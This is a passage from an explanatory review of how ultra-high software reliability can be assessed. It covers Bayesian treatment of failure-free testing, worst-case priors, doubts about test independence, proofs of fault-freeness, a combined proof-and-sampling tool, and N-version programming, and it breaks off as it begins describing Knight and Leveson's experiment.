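Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, developed formulas for programs tested on separate inputs. The first author, Keith Miller, is not the Miller of the 1988 NASA report. The formulas use a beta prior instead of a gamma, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where p is the probability of failure per input. After n inputs with r failures, the posterior mean is (a + r)/(a + b + n). An assessor who starts with a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and sees no failures therefore estimates the failure probability at 1/(n + 2). Reaching an estimate of 10^-3 takes 998 inputs without a failure, and reaching 10^-9 takes about a billion.

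The formulas also let a tester revise the estimate when the expected mix of inputs changes. This partly solves Littlewood's problem of testing in one environment and predicting in another. In a hypothetical case, 90 per cent of inputs are expected to be of kind A and 10 per cent of kind B, and a program handles 900 of A and 100 of B without failing. With a uniform prior for each kind, the estimated failure probability is about 0.002. If the mix in service is half and half, the estimate rises to 0.0055, because the program was tested much less on B. The calculation can only reweight kinds of input that the testers thought of and tried.

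If the tester in the same example had treated all 1,000 inputs as one kind, with one uniform prior, the estimate would have been 0.001 instead of 0.002. Dividing the inputs into two kinds doubles the estimate, even though the tester has the same data and claims the same ignorance in both cases, so it is unclear which prior represents having no opinion. Further work has looked for better priors. For example, *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* looked for other information about a program that an assessor could combine with Miller's formulas.

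Littlewood and Wright used the beta distribution to decide what should happen after a failed test. The question came up for a reactor protection system with a required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-3. The reactor's owner had volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands and to treat any failure as failing the test. With a uniform prior, 99 per cent confidence in that pfd requires 4,602 demands without a failure, only one fewer than the classical method requires.

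If a demand failed, the usual policy would be to repair the fault, treat the program as new, and run the same test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this policy is not always cautious. A program that can be retested without limit will eventually pass, however bad it is. An early failure is also evidence against the program and its developers, and treating the repaired program as new discards that evidence.

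They proposed counting all the demands since testing began. With one failure, the required total is 6,635. If the program fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on demand 2,033, the next test is as long as the original, and if it fails on the last demand of the original test, the next test needs only 2,033.

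Littlewood and Wright disliked that last result, because failing a test should never make the next one easier. They traced it to the way engineers had stated the requirement, as a limit on the pfd. Being 99 per cent sure that the pfd is below 10^-3 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, with no indication of how much higher. They preferred to require a given chance of surviving a given number of future demands. With a uniform prior and n clean demands, the chance of surviving the next m is

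(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m).

A program that has handled 4,602 demands without failing has an 82 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure. If the requirement is that 82 per cent chance, and the program fails on the last demand of its test, it must then handle 5,079 more without failing. Littlewood and Wright proved that, for any requirement covering more than one future demand, the next test is longer than the one the program failed.

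Their model assumes that repairs leave the pfd unchanged. They don't count removing a fault as an improvement because, they argue, nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the pfd. They concede that the model is not cautious enough in ignoring the possibility that a repair makes the program much worse.

### When the expert can state only one belief

A gamma or beta prior requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Experts find this very hard, and a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may imply beliefs that the expert doesn't hold. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked what follows from a single belief, such as "I am 99 per cent sure that the pfd is no more than 10^-4". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, reports the worst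 result given by any prior consistent with that belief.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether a looser version of this reasoning was ever sound. They had met it in the discussions about licensing Sizewell B, where some of the argument seemed to be that, because experts were reasonably confident that the pfd was better than 10^-4, it was safe to treat it as 10^-3.

Let y be the claimed limit on the pfd and x the expert's doubt, so that the expert is 1 − x confident that the pfd is at most y. The quantity of interest is the expected pfd, the average over the expert's beliefs, which is also the probability that the system fails on the next randomly chosen demand. To make it as large as possible, the worst prior puts all of the 1 − x exactly at y, and puts all of the doubt on a system that fails every time. The expected pfd is then

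y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

For x = 0.01 and y = 10^-4, this is 0.0101. The expert is 99 per cent sure that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but can safely claim only about one failure in 100. The 1 per cent doubt accounts for almost all of that figure. To claim 10^-3, the expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence in 10^-4. To claim 10^-9, the doubt would have to be smaller than one in a billion, however good the system might otherwise be.

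Clean tests reduce this figure very quickly, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one. After n clean demands, the worst prior is one where the doubt falls on a system bad enough to raise the average but good enough to have a fair chance of passing. For large n, that system's pfd is roughly 1/n higher than y. The results for the same expert are as follows.

| Clean demands | Highest expected pfd |
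|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 |

After the first few demands, a doubt of x adds about x/(2.7n) to the expected pfd, where n is the number of clean demands. A hundred clean demands are enough to justify an argument like the one for Sizewell, because the expert can then claim 10^-3 with a wide margin.

However, the expected pfd never falls below y. An expert who is 99 per cent sure that the pfd is no worse than 10^-4, and states no other belief, cannot claim 10^-5 even after a billion clean demands, because the worst prior still has most of its weight exactly at 10^-4. Bishop and colleagues accept that no real expert would reason this way. The expert could state a second belief about a lower limit, but people are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Another way to remove the floor is to give some probability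 to the system having no faults.

The method can save much testing even at ultra-high levels if the prior is strong enough. An expert who is already 99 per cent sure that a system's pfd is at most 10^-9 needs about 3.7 million failure-free demands to bring the expected pfd down to 2 × 10^-9, while an assessor who starts from a uniform prior needs about 500 million. But the expert needs grounds for that 99 per cent confidence before testing begins, and the test can supply hardly any of them.

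Experience suggests that assessors should not put the doubt too low. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that a thorough assessment before operation can be badly wrong. Strigini (2023) proposed studying past cases to find out how much to doubt each kind of claim about each kind of system. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he described the expensive analyses behind very low accident claims as "so often wrong". If even one in a hundred were wrong, x would be 0.01, and the calculation above would apply to them.

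### If the tests are not independent

All of these results assume that each demand is an independent trial. This is plausible for a reactor protection system that acts rarely and is reset each time, but an assessor can seldom be certain of it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how a little doubt about independence affects the conclusion.

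They used a model with two parameters. One is the pfd, p, and the other is the probability, c, that a failure on one demand leads to a failure on the next. The probability of n clean demands is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p))^(n−1).

If c equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If c is larger than p, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. If c = 1, every demand has the same outcome as the one before it, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − p, however many tests are run. A system with a pfd just above 10^-4 would then have about a 0.9999 chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

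Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who all expected a pfd of 10^-4 on average. Before testing, they were 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that the pfd was no higher than that. Each also gave a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation between successive tests and 5 per cent to negative correlation. If the assessors ignore possible correlation and treat the tests as independent, their confidence rises towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. If they allow for it, their confidence in the worst case rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this fall happens whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. The possibility of negative correlation made almost no difference, since a system whose failures are spread out is unlikely to pass a long test.

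More failure-free tests can reduce confidence in a program, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a program has a pfd of 10^-5 and that its test outcomes are independent. The assessor gives the remaining 5 per cent to a pfd of 10^-3 with perfectly correlated outcomes, perhaps because a faulty oracle approves everything. The program then completes a million test demands without a recorded failure. This would be very unlikely under the first hypothesis, which predicts about ten failures, but would have a 99.9 per cent chance under the second. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis therefore falls from 95 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

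The fall to zero is a mathematical limit and a worst case, so a sensible assessor would not draw that conclusion from every long test. It also depends on a prior that gives no probability to a pfd of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which an assessor who allows for a program without faults reaches much the same confidence with or without assuming independence. Their model also gives every pair of neighbouring tests the same correlation, so it cannot represent failures that cluster in a particular season or on a particular route.

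They recommend using the calculation as a check. If weakening the independence assumption hardly changes an assessor's confidence, the assessor can keep the simple result. If it changes that confidence a lot, the testers should find out whether their inputs were too easy or their oracle was missing failures. These doubts matter more for claims near 10^-9, because the test would have to be so long that even a small probability of correlated tests would dominate the result.

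### Whether a subjective prior is acceptable

Littlewood and Wright note that people trained in classical statistics often question the Bayesian reliance on a prior. Two assessors can see the same failure-free test and reach different conclusions because they started with different opinions. A manufacturer also has an interest in starting with a favourable prior.

The usual reply is that classical methods also depend on assumptions, but unstated ones. The classical bound matches the Bayesian one with a flat prior, so an engineer who reads "99 per cent confident" as a probability about this particular program has in effect adopted that prior, including its great weight on high failure rates. Littlewood and Wright add that classical statistics has no formal way to turn a bound on the failure rate into a prediction. Engineers often treat the bound or the best estimate as the true value instead,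 which ignores their uncertainty about it. A Bayesian has to write the assumptions down, so a regulator can dispute them.

How much the experts' disagreement matters depends on the reliability claimed. In one case that Bishop and colleagues calculated, one expert is 90 per cent confident that a pfd is at most 5 × 10^-4, and another is 99 per cent confident. Before any testing, the highest expected pfds consistent with their beliefs are 0.100 and 0.0105, almost a factor of ten apart. After 1,000 demands without a failure, they are 0.00054 and 0.00050. At this level, a test of practical length largely removes the disagreement, and the subjectivity of the prior does little harm.

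At ultra-high reliability levels, no practical test can settle a disagreement between assessors' prior beliefs. Suppose one assessor thinks a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour is ten times as likely as 10^-6, and another thinks the reverse. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the first assessor's odds have moved from 10:1 to 10.1:1, and the second still favours 10^-6 by 9.9:1. The objection that the conclusion would rest on opinion is therefore right, but abandoning the Bayesian method would not help, because a classical calculation cannot support a claim of 10^-9 from 10,000 hours either.

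Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that a very strong prior must have a scientific foundation. They expected that an assessor who started with a good record for the development process and then saw a long test without failures would be more confident than one who started with no opinion, though not dramatically. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts could more easily defend a belief that a program has some chance of containing no faults at all. An engineer who has verified a very simple program might reasonably say this, but would find it much harder to put a number on the chance that a complex program has faults but almost never fails.

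## What can a proof of correctness add to testing?

A proof of correctness tries to show, by reasoning about the program itself, that it will handle every possible input properly, whereas testing covers only some inputs. If the reasoning holds, the program has no fault of the kind the proof covers, and its rate of that kind of failure is zero. Testing without failures cannot support that claim, because it always leaves room for a small failure rate. But a proof gives no information about how often the program would fail if the proof were wrong.

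This work is usually called formal verification. Engineers write the requirements and the design, and sometimes the code, in a mathematical language. They then prove that the design meets the requirements, using software that generates or checks the steps of the proof. The proof may cover everything the program should do, or only one property, such as never dividing by zero.

No proof is beyond doubt, so an assessor who relies on one should state, as a probability, their confidence that the program is fault-free, meaning that it has no fault that could cause the failure in question. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) counts only faults that could violate a safety requirement in the intended use. A flight control program with a misspelt maintenance message could still be fault-free in this sense.

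Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, thought that many engineers already reasoned this way without saying so. In their experience, people who built or approved life-critical software thought of an extra verification step as raising the chance that the program had no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering a limit on the failure rate.

### A probability that does not shrink with time

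Suppose that a program either has no relevant fault or fails on each demand with probability p. Its chance of surviving n independent demands is

P(survive n demands) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − p)^n.

A fault-free program survives every demand, so the first term does not depend on the number of demands, n. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance of survival never falls below the probability that the program is fault-free. An assessor who relies on a failure rate alone in effect sets the first term to zero, so the estimated chance of survival falls towards zero as n grows.

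Bertolino and Strigini compared three systems with very different amounts of use. We can calculate from their figures how low each system's failure probability per use must be for it to have a 90 per cent chance of never failing.

| System | Uses over the product's life | Failure probability per use |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system: 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 1.8 × 10^-3 |
| Flight-critical system: 400 aircraft, 300 flights a year each for 30 years | 3.6 million | 2.9 × 10^-8 |
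| Critical car system: 1 million cars, 300 trips a year each for 10 years | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10^-11 |

About 1,700 failure-free test demands would give 95 per cent confidence in the reactor's figure, while the car would need 85 billion failure-free trips. A 90 per cent probability of being fault-free gives the same 90 per cent chance of survival in all three rows. Bertolino and Strigini concluded that moderate confidence that a product has no faults can be worth more than a very low failure rate when the product has a long life.

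A failure rate is valid for one operational profile, but a claim that a program is fault-free still holds when the mix of inputs changes, provided that the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that this would help car suppliers, who may develop a component before they know which vehicle it will go into.

They also argue that 90 per cent confidence in fault-freeness would satisfy the aviation requirement that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the life of an aircraft type, but they do not think regulators or the public would accept it alone. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the program had a fault, and such a fault made it fail on one flight in a hundred, the average risk on the next flight would be one in a thousand. Some testing is needed to show that even a faulty program would fail less often than that. Bertolino and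 Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission and that a single realistic test would have exposed.

### What a clean test adds

Suppose that an assessor gives a program a probability P of being fault-free, and that the program then runs for t hours without failing. Its chance of surviving a further s hours is

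(P + (1 − P) × exp(−λ(t + s))) / (P + (1 − P) × exp(−λt)),

where λ is the failure rate that the program has if it is faulty. Nobody knows λ. Like Bishop and colleagues, Strigini and Povyakalo avoid having to guess by using the value that gives the lowest answer.

Again, the worst failure rate is intermediate. Suppose P = 0.9 and the program has passed a clean test of 1,000 hours. If the suspected fault would cause a failure every 100 hours on average, the test would almost certainly have exposed it, so the program is almost certainly fault-free and its chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is above 99.99 per cent. If the fault would cause a failure every 100,000 hours, it could easily have escaped the test, but it is also unlikely to appear in the next 1,000 hours, and the chance of survival is 99.9 per cent. That chance is lowest when the fault would cause a failure about every 1,390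 hours.

To find it, write x for exp(−λt), the chance that a faulty program passes the test. With s equal to t, the formula becomes

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x),

which is lowest at x = 0.487, where its value is 0.974. With s equal to 10t, x² becomes x^11, and the lowest value is 0.927, at x = 0.781. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives the following results.

| Confidence in fault-freeness before the test | Lowest chance of surviving another t hours | Lowest chance of surviving another 10t hours |
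|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| None (flat prior over all failure rates) | 50% | 9.1% |

The results depend only on the length of the future period relative to the failure-free test period, so they apply equally to a test of a week or a year. For a fixed test period, the guaranteed chance of survival falls towards the starting confidence as the future period grows, but never below it.

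An assessor might spread their belief about λ over a range of values. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this never gives a lower answer than the worst single rate, because faulty programs with lower rates are more likely both to pass the test and to run without failure afterwards. The assessor therefore has to state and defend only P. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derived worst-case chances of failure-free operation for whole collections of such problems.

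A prior that looks pessimistic can give a much more optimistic answer than the worst case. Suppose the assessor believes that a faulty program could have any probability of failure on demand between zero and one, all equally likely. A faulty program would then fail half of its demands on average, so 1,000 clean demands would nearly rule it out. With P = 0.9, the chance of surviving 1,000 more would be 99.994 per cent, which leaves about a one in 18,000 chance of a failure. In the worst case, the chance of surviving is 97.4 per cent, and the chance of a failure is about one in 38.

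The worst-case failure rate also depends on the prediction. For predicting survival for another 10,000 hours after a 1,000-hour test, it is about one failure every 4,000 hours instead of one every 1,390. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against using the worst case for one prediction as a cautious basis for a different claim about the system.

How much this helps with ultra-high reliability depends on how the requirement is stated. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 100 million hours in all. If the system has a 90 per cent probability of being fault-free, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing in that time. Reaching the same figure from the flat prior would take 900 million hours of failure-free testing. Nearly all of the assurance comes from the initial belief that the system is fault-free, since 10,000 hours of failure-free testing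 would raise the guaranteed chance only to 90.01 per cent.

A limit on the risk in the next hour is harder to meet. With P = 0.9, the worst-case chance of failing in the next hour after t failure-free hours is about 0.039/t, so reducing it to 10^-9 takes 39 million failure-free hours, or about 4,500 years. This is roughly one twenty-fifth of the time needed with the flat prior. With P = 0.99, it takes 3.7 million hours, or about 420 years. A belief in fault-freeness can therefore greatly reduce the amount of simulated testing needed, but testing in real time would still take too long unless the belief is far stronger than 99 per cent.

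A single relevant failure would invalidate the argument, because a fault-free program cannot fail. P would drop to zero, and the assessor would have to assume a high failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service until they have fixed the cause, or shown that the design was not responsible or that the fault is acceptably unlikely to cause another failure.

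### Why researchers at NASA turned to proof

In 1991, the year Butler and Finelli first presented their argument against testing, Butler also co-wrote a proposal for an alternative. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) suggested that engineers should design critical systems from the start so that their correctness could be proved. Engineers would use measured failure rates to calculate the risk from worn-out or broken parts, and proof to establish that there were no design errors.

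One of their examples is a set of five processors that vote on each result. Each processor fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the probability of system failure must be below 10^-9. The chance that one of the five fails during a ten-hour flight is about 5 in 10,000, so only about two in a million such failures may bring down the whole system. Showing this by experiment would mean causing more than a million faults and watching the system recover from each. At one minute per fault, this would take about 1.9 years without a break. Johnson and Butler proposed instead to design the system so that no single processor failure could bring it down, and to prove that the design had this property. Engineers would then not need to measure by experiment how often a single failure brings down the system.

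They did not try to estimate the remaining risk from design errors, writing that "once proven correct, the design is assumed correct for all analyses." This assumption sets the probability of being fault-free to one in the survival formula. But they acknowledged that a proof could start from false assumptions, that the requirements could be incomplete, and that a fault in the proof-checking software could cause it to accept an invalid proof. An assessor who accepts those points should use a probability below one.

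Johnson and Butler thought the main benefit of formal methods might come from preparing a proof, which forces designers to examine their system in detail and keep it simple. They cited experience with IBM's Cleanroom method, in which developers wrote mathematical specifications and argued informally that their programs met them. These developers found more than 90 per cent of the defects before first running the program, compared with a customary 60 per cent. Testing still uncovered numerous faults, and Johnson and Butler concluded that life-critical systems also needed machine-checked proofs.

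A method could greatly reduce the number of faults in a program and still provide almost no support for a claim that none remain. Suppose that a program starts with 50 faults and that a method has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them all is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent.

Butler and Finelli admitted that they had no experimental basis for preferring proof. Researchers could compare formal verification with its main alternative, which is to run several different programs for the same task, but only at low or moderate reliability. At ultra-high reliability, they wrote, the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on "nonexperimental reasoning". The argument that rules out testing one program to 10^-9 also rules out an experiment to show that a development method reliably produces such programs.

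### How a proof can mislead

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. First, the people or software that produce a proof can make mistakes, and learning that a proof is wrong does not reveal whether the program's failure rate is high or low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second problem, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real system may not match that description. Engineers in other fields allow for such mismatches by making a design stronger than their model requires, for example by adding more steel, but there is usually no equivalent for software.

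In 1993, they thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any problem. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) examined the possible sources of error and suggested how much an assessor should worry about each.

The requirements may be wrong. Rushby thought this was the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he left it out of his estimate because he expected people to rely on proof mainly for small, simple programs, such as a proved backup to a tested main system. The requirements for these programs would come straight from the safety case for the whole system, so a mistake in them would undermine that case as well as the software.

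Rushby's greatest concern about proof itself was that the requirements may be right but badly translated into logic. If the formal statements contradict one another, an engineer can prove anything from them, though there are technical methods for ruling this out. Statements that are consistent but mean the wrong thing are harder to catch. He reports that researchers who ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications in a formal language called Z, including some of industrial significance, found flaws in most of them. Others found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, although none invalidated the theorems he had proved. He recommends testing a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it, and checking that attempts to prove statements that should not follow fail.

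The proof may leave something out. Engineers often prove an algorithm or a design and then translate it into code by hand, which can introduce new faults. The proof may also treat numbers as exact, while the computer rounds them. Rushby recommends extending the proof as far as is practical and then testing the program thoroughly on the machine that will run it. These tests complement the proof because they can expose assumptions in it that do not hold.

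Finally, the proof software may accept a false theorem. Rushby worried about this least, although it tends to be the main concern of people outside the field. Some theorem provers rely on a very small core program, so a mistake elsewhere in the software cannot produce a false proof. The core of one such prover, HOL Light, has about 400 lines, and its developers used a strengthened version of the prover to prove the core sound. All the major verification systems had contained flaws, but Rushby knew of no false theorem that anyone had then used in a larger project.

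Rushby thought that an assessor could reasonably put the probability of a mistake at about 10^-4 for the formal statements, about the same for gaps in the proof, and 10^-5 or less for the proof software, which gives a total doubt of about 2 × 10^-4. He ranked the risks from personal experience and did not derive the figures from counts of failed proofs. The figures also omit the risk of wrong requirements. If an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the requirements contain a dangerous mistake, the total doubt is about 50 times larger than Rushby's figure, and improving the proof would hardly reduce it.

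### Where the probability could come from

Bertolino and Strigini described two situations in which more than 90 per cent confidence in fault-freeness might be plausible. In the first, the program is very simple and its developers have checked it exhaustively. An example is a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no. In the second, the program is more complicated but the claim is narrower. Its developers might prove only that it can never become stuck, or show that it could affect safety in only a few well-understood ways and rule out each one.

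To turn such a judgment into a number, an assessor needs a record of similar cases, such as how many of a company's earlier programs turned out to have faults, or how often a method of proof had missed faults. Bertolino and Strigini saw no special statistical difficulty in this, but said that nobody was collecting the figures. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini found that the tools had improved and people had more experience with them, but there was still no record of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

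A modest claim about a development method would not need a very large record. If all n programs built with the method so far have been successes, then with a uniform prior, the probability that the next one will not be a success is 1/(n + 2). The same formula estimates the probability of failure on the next input for a program that has handled n inputs without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini used this formula in 1993 to show how little a team's past successes can support a claim of ultra-high reliability. After 8 fault-free programs, it gives 90 per cent confidence that the next will be fault-free, and after 98 it gives 99 per cent. Reducing the doubt to 10^-4, Rushby's figure for the formal statements alone, would take 9,998 fault-free programs. If the earlier programs were comparable and fault-free, a 90 per cent claim would need far less evidence than a direct test of a failure rate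 of 10^-9.

Both conditions are hard to check. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are, and an old program that has never failed may still contain a fault that nothing has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such programs as "quasi-fault-free", with a very small failure rate instead of zero. The first term of the survival formula then also shrinks over time, though slowly. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a new program's failure rate is no worse than 10^-9 per hour, the first term is 0.81 after 100 million hours. If the evidence supports only a rate of 10^-8, it is 0.33. A service record alone therefore cannot guarantee survival over a period much longer than the record. Any further confidence has to come from the proof or from other analysis of the program.

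In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed to test the hypothesis that checking a program more thoroughly justifies more confidence in the same claim, that the program has no faults, and that certification supports predictions of safe operation through this confidence. They wanted to find out whether the argument would work with realistic probabilities and whether certifiers would find it plausible.

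Rushby and colleagues planned to ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had all passed the same checks on their detailed requirements, and to say how many might ever fail because those requirements were flawed. They would also count how many such programs were already in use and had never failed in that way. They said each approach had weaknesses. The certifiers' answers would be opinions about events that few of them had seen, and the count would miss any fault that had not yet caused a failure. The researchers also planned to model how confidence would grow as a fleet expanded without accidents.

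### Proving part of a program and sampling the rest

Proof software may be able to handle most of a program's inputs but not all of them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that uses proof where it succeeds and random testing where it doesn't. DiSE divides the possible inputs into regions according to the branches that the program takes. For each region, it uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to try to show that every input follows the same path and gives the same verdict. If the solver succeeds, the region needs no further tests; otherwise, DiSE can run the program on random inputs from that region.

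The method reports an interval for how often the program behaves correctly. The interval's width depends on the remaining statistical uncertainty in the regions DiSE has sampled and on the total probability of the regions it has neither sampled nor resolved by proof. At each step, DiSE selects the action with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty relative to the resources used. The statistical method accounts for repeated checks of the results, so DiSE can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough without weakening the stated confidence.

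Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a safety monitor that can go wrong only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57 per cent of the total. One query to the solver shows that all smaller inputs are safe, which resolves 99.43 per cent of the probability. The solver cannot analyse a condition in the rest of the program, so DiSE samples only inputs of 50 or more. Each of these runs gives about as much evidence as 176 ordinary random tests, which would rarely reach that part of the program.

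They also calculated what this could do for a failure probability of 10^-9 per input. Sampling alone needs about 3 billion clean runs for 95 per cent confidence. If proof has covered everything except a region with probability w, the number of clean runs needed inside that region is

n = 3w / 10^-9.

For w = 10^-3, this is 3 million runs, and for w = 10^-6 it is 3,000. If w is below 10^-9, no runs are needed, because the program could fail on every input in the region and still meet the target.

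For a flight control program with ten inputs a second, showing a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by sampling alone would take 108 trillion runs without a failure. If proof covered all but a millionth of the input probability, 108 million would be enough. Ashmore's test bench, which checks 320 cases a second on one core, could run them in about four days. This estimate, like the earlier ones for that bench, optimistically treats each control cycle as a separate test.

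The calculation also assumes that the engineers know the operational profile exactly. The proved regions contribute no failures whatever the profile, but the value of w depends on it. If the unresolved inputs occurred ten times as often in service as the engineers assumed, the real limit on the failure probability would be ten times the calculated one. Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about the profile to future work. Their guarantee also depends on the solver being correct, so the doubts about proof software apply here too.

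DiSE's experiments dealt with much less demanding targets. Ray and Thakkar took 601 small programs from a public collection for testing verification tools, and excluded those that their tool could not handle, that took no variable input, that crashed during analysis or that ran too long. They tried three methods on the remaining 126, with a limit of 2,000 runs each. The table shows how often each method found the exact answer, and the typical margin of error on either side of its estimate.

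| Method | Programs with an exact result | Median margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Proof only | 51 | 0.043 |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.0030 |

The combined method gave more exact answers than proof alone, but sampling alone had the smallest typical margin. Ray and Thakkar explain that sampling gives narrow intervals for the many programs whose true rate is close to zero. All of these margins are far larger than 10^-9. The programs came without data about real use, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that each input was a number from 0 to 99, with small numbers the most common.

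DiSE's clearest gain was on a program that classifies a server's load, where the task was to decide whether the rate of high loads was above or below a given threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs even when the true rate was extremely close to the threshold, while ordinary sampling could not decide the close cases within 200,000 runs. However, the load had only 10,000 possible values, so running the program once on each would have given the exact answer. All the input ranges in the experiments were small enough to list in full. The tool also handles only programs that have no uncontrolled randomness and whose inputs vary independently, and it treats numbers as integers that never overflow. A flight control program has far more possible inputs, and its sensor readings are related to one another, so the method would need a different way of calculating w.

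## Can several different programs together support the claim?

Instead of relying on one program, engineers could write several for the same task and combine them so that a mistake in one causes harm only if another is wrong at the same time. Each program would then need only modest reliability, which testing can demonstrate, and the combination might still be ultra-reliable.

Hardware engineers can run three processors side by side and take a majority vote of their outputs. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs, called versions, from one specification. All the versions receive the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives the right answer whenever at least two of them do.

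The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that cost held it back, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Large language models now write programs so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Earlier uses were in safety-critical systems. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on different processors and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could still land safely without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed.

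### What independence would buy

Butler and Finelli worked through the case of three versions that each give a wrong answer on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, any two of them fail on the same input with probability 10^-12. There are three pairs, so the voted system fails on about 3 × 10^-12 of its inputs. At one input a second, its probability of failing in an hour is

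3 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^-8.

Each version alone would fail about once every 12 days. A team could show with 95 per cent confidence that a version's failure probability is at most 10^-6 per input by running 3 million inputs without a failure, which takes five weeks at one a second. Showing a failure rate of 1.08 × 10^-8 per hour by testing the voted system directly would take about 32,000 years.

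The reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without it, Butler and Finelli say only that the system's probability of failing in an hour lies between zero and about 10^-2. The true upper limit is about half that, because the system fails only when at least two versions fail. For hardware, engineers can defend the assumption by pointing to separate boxes, separate power supplies and shielding. But programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and physical separation does not prevent two programmers from making the same mistake.

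Could a team measure the dependence and allow for it? The exact probability that the voted system fails on an input is

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail).

Following an argument of Miller's, Butler and Finelli split each of the first three terms into the product that independence would give and a remainder that reflects the dependence. The products are tiny because they multiply two small numbers, but the remainders are not multiplied by anything small. The system fails at least as often as any one pair fails together. For a system failure rate of 10^-9 per hour at one input a second, each pair may therefore fail together on no more than one input in 3.6 trillion. Establishing that by experiment takes as much testing as the voted system itself would have needed.

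A long test without joint failures can mislead. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If the versions failed independently, the chance of a joint failure in any hour would be about 10^-10 for each pair. Suppose joint failures actually occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. A team that ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

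Butler and Finelli asked whether researchers could find a general formula that predicts joint failures from easily measured quantities. They saw no hope of deriving one from basic laws, so it would have to come from experiments. To check it in the ultra-high range, researchers would need many multi-version systems and more than 100,000 years of testing on each. Experiments on less reliable programs can show that failures are not independent at that level of reliability, but success there would not carry over to 10^-9.

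### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson ran such an experiment in the mid-1980s. They gave one specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student, working alone, wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on simulated radar echoes and fifteen mostly geometric conditions. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

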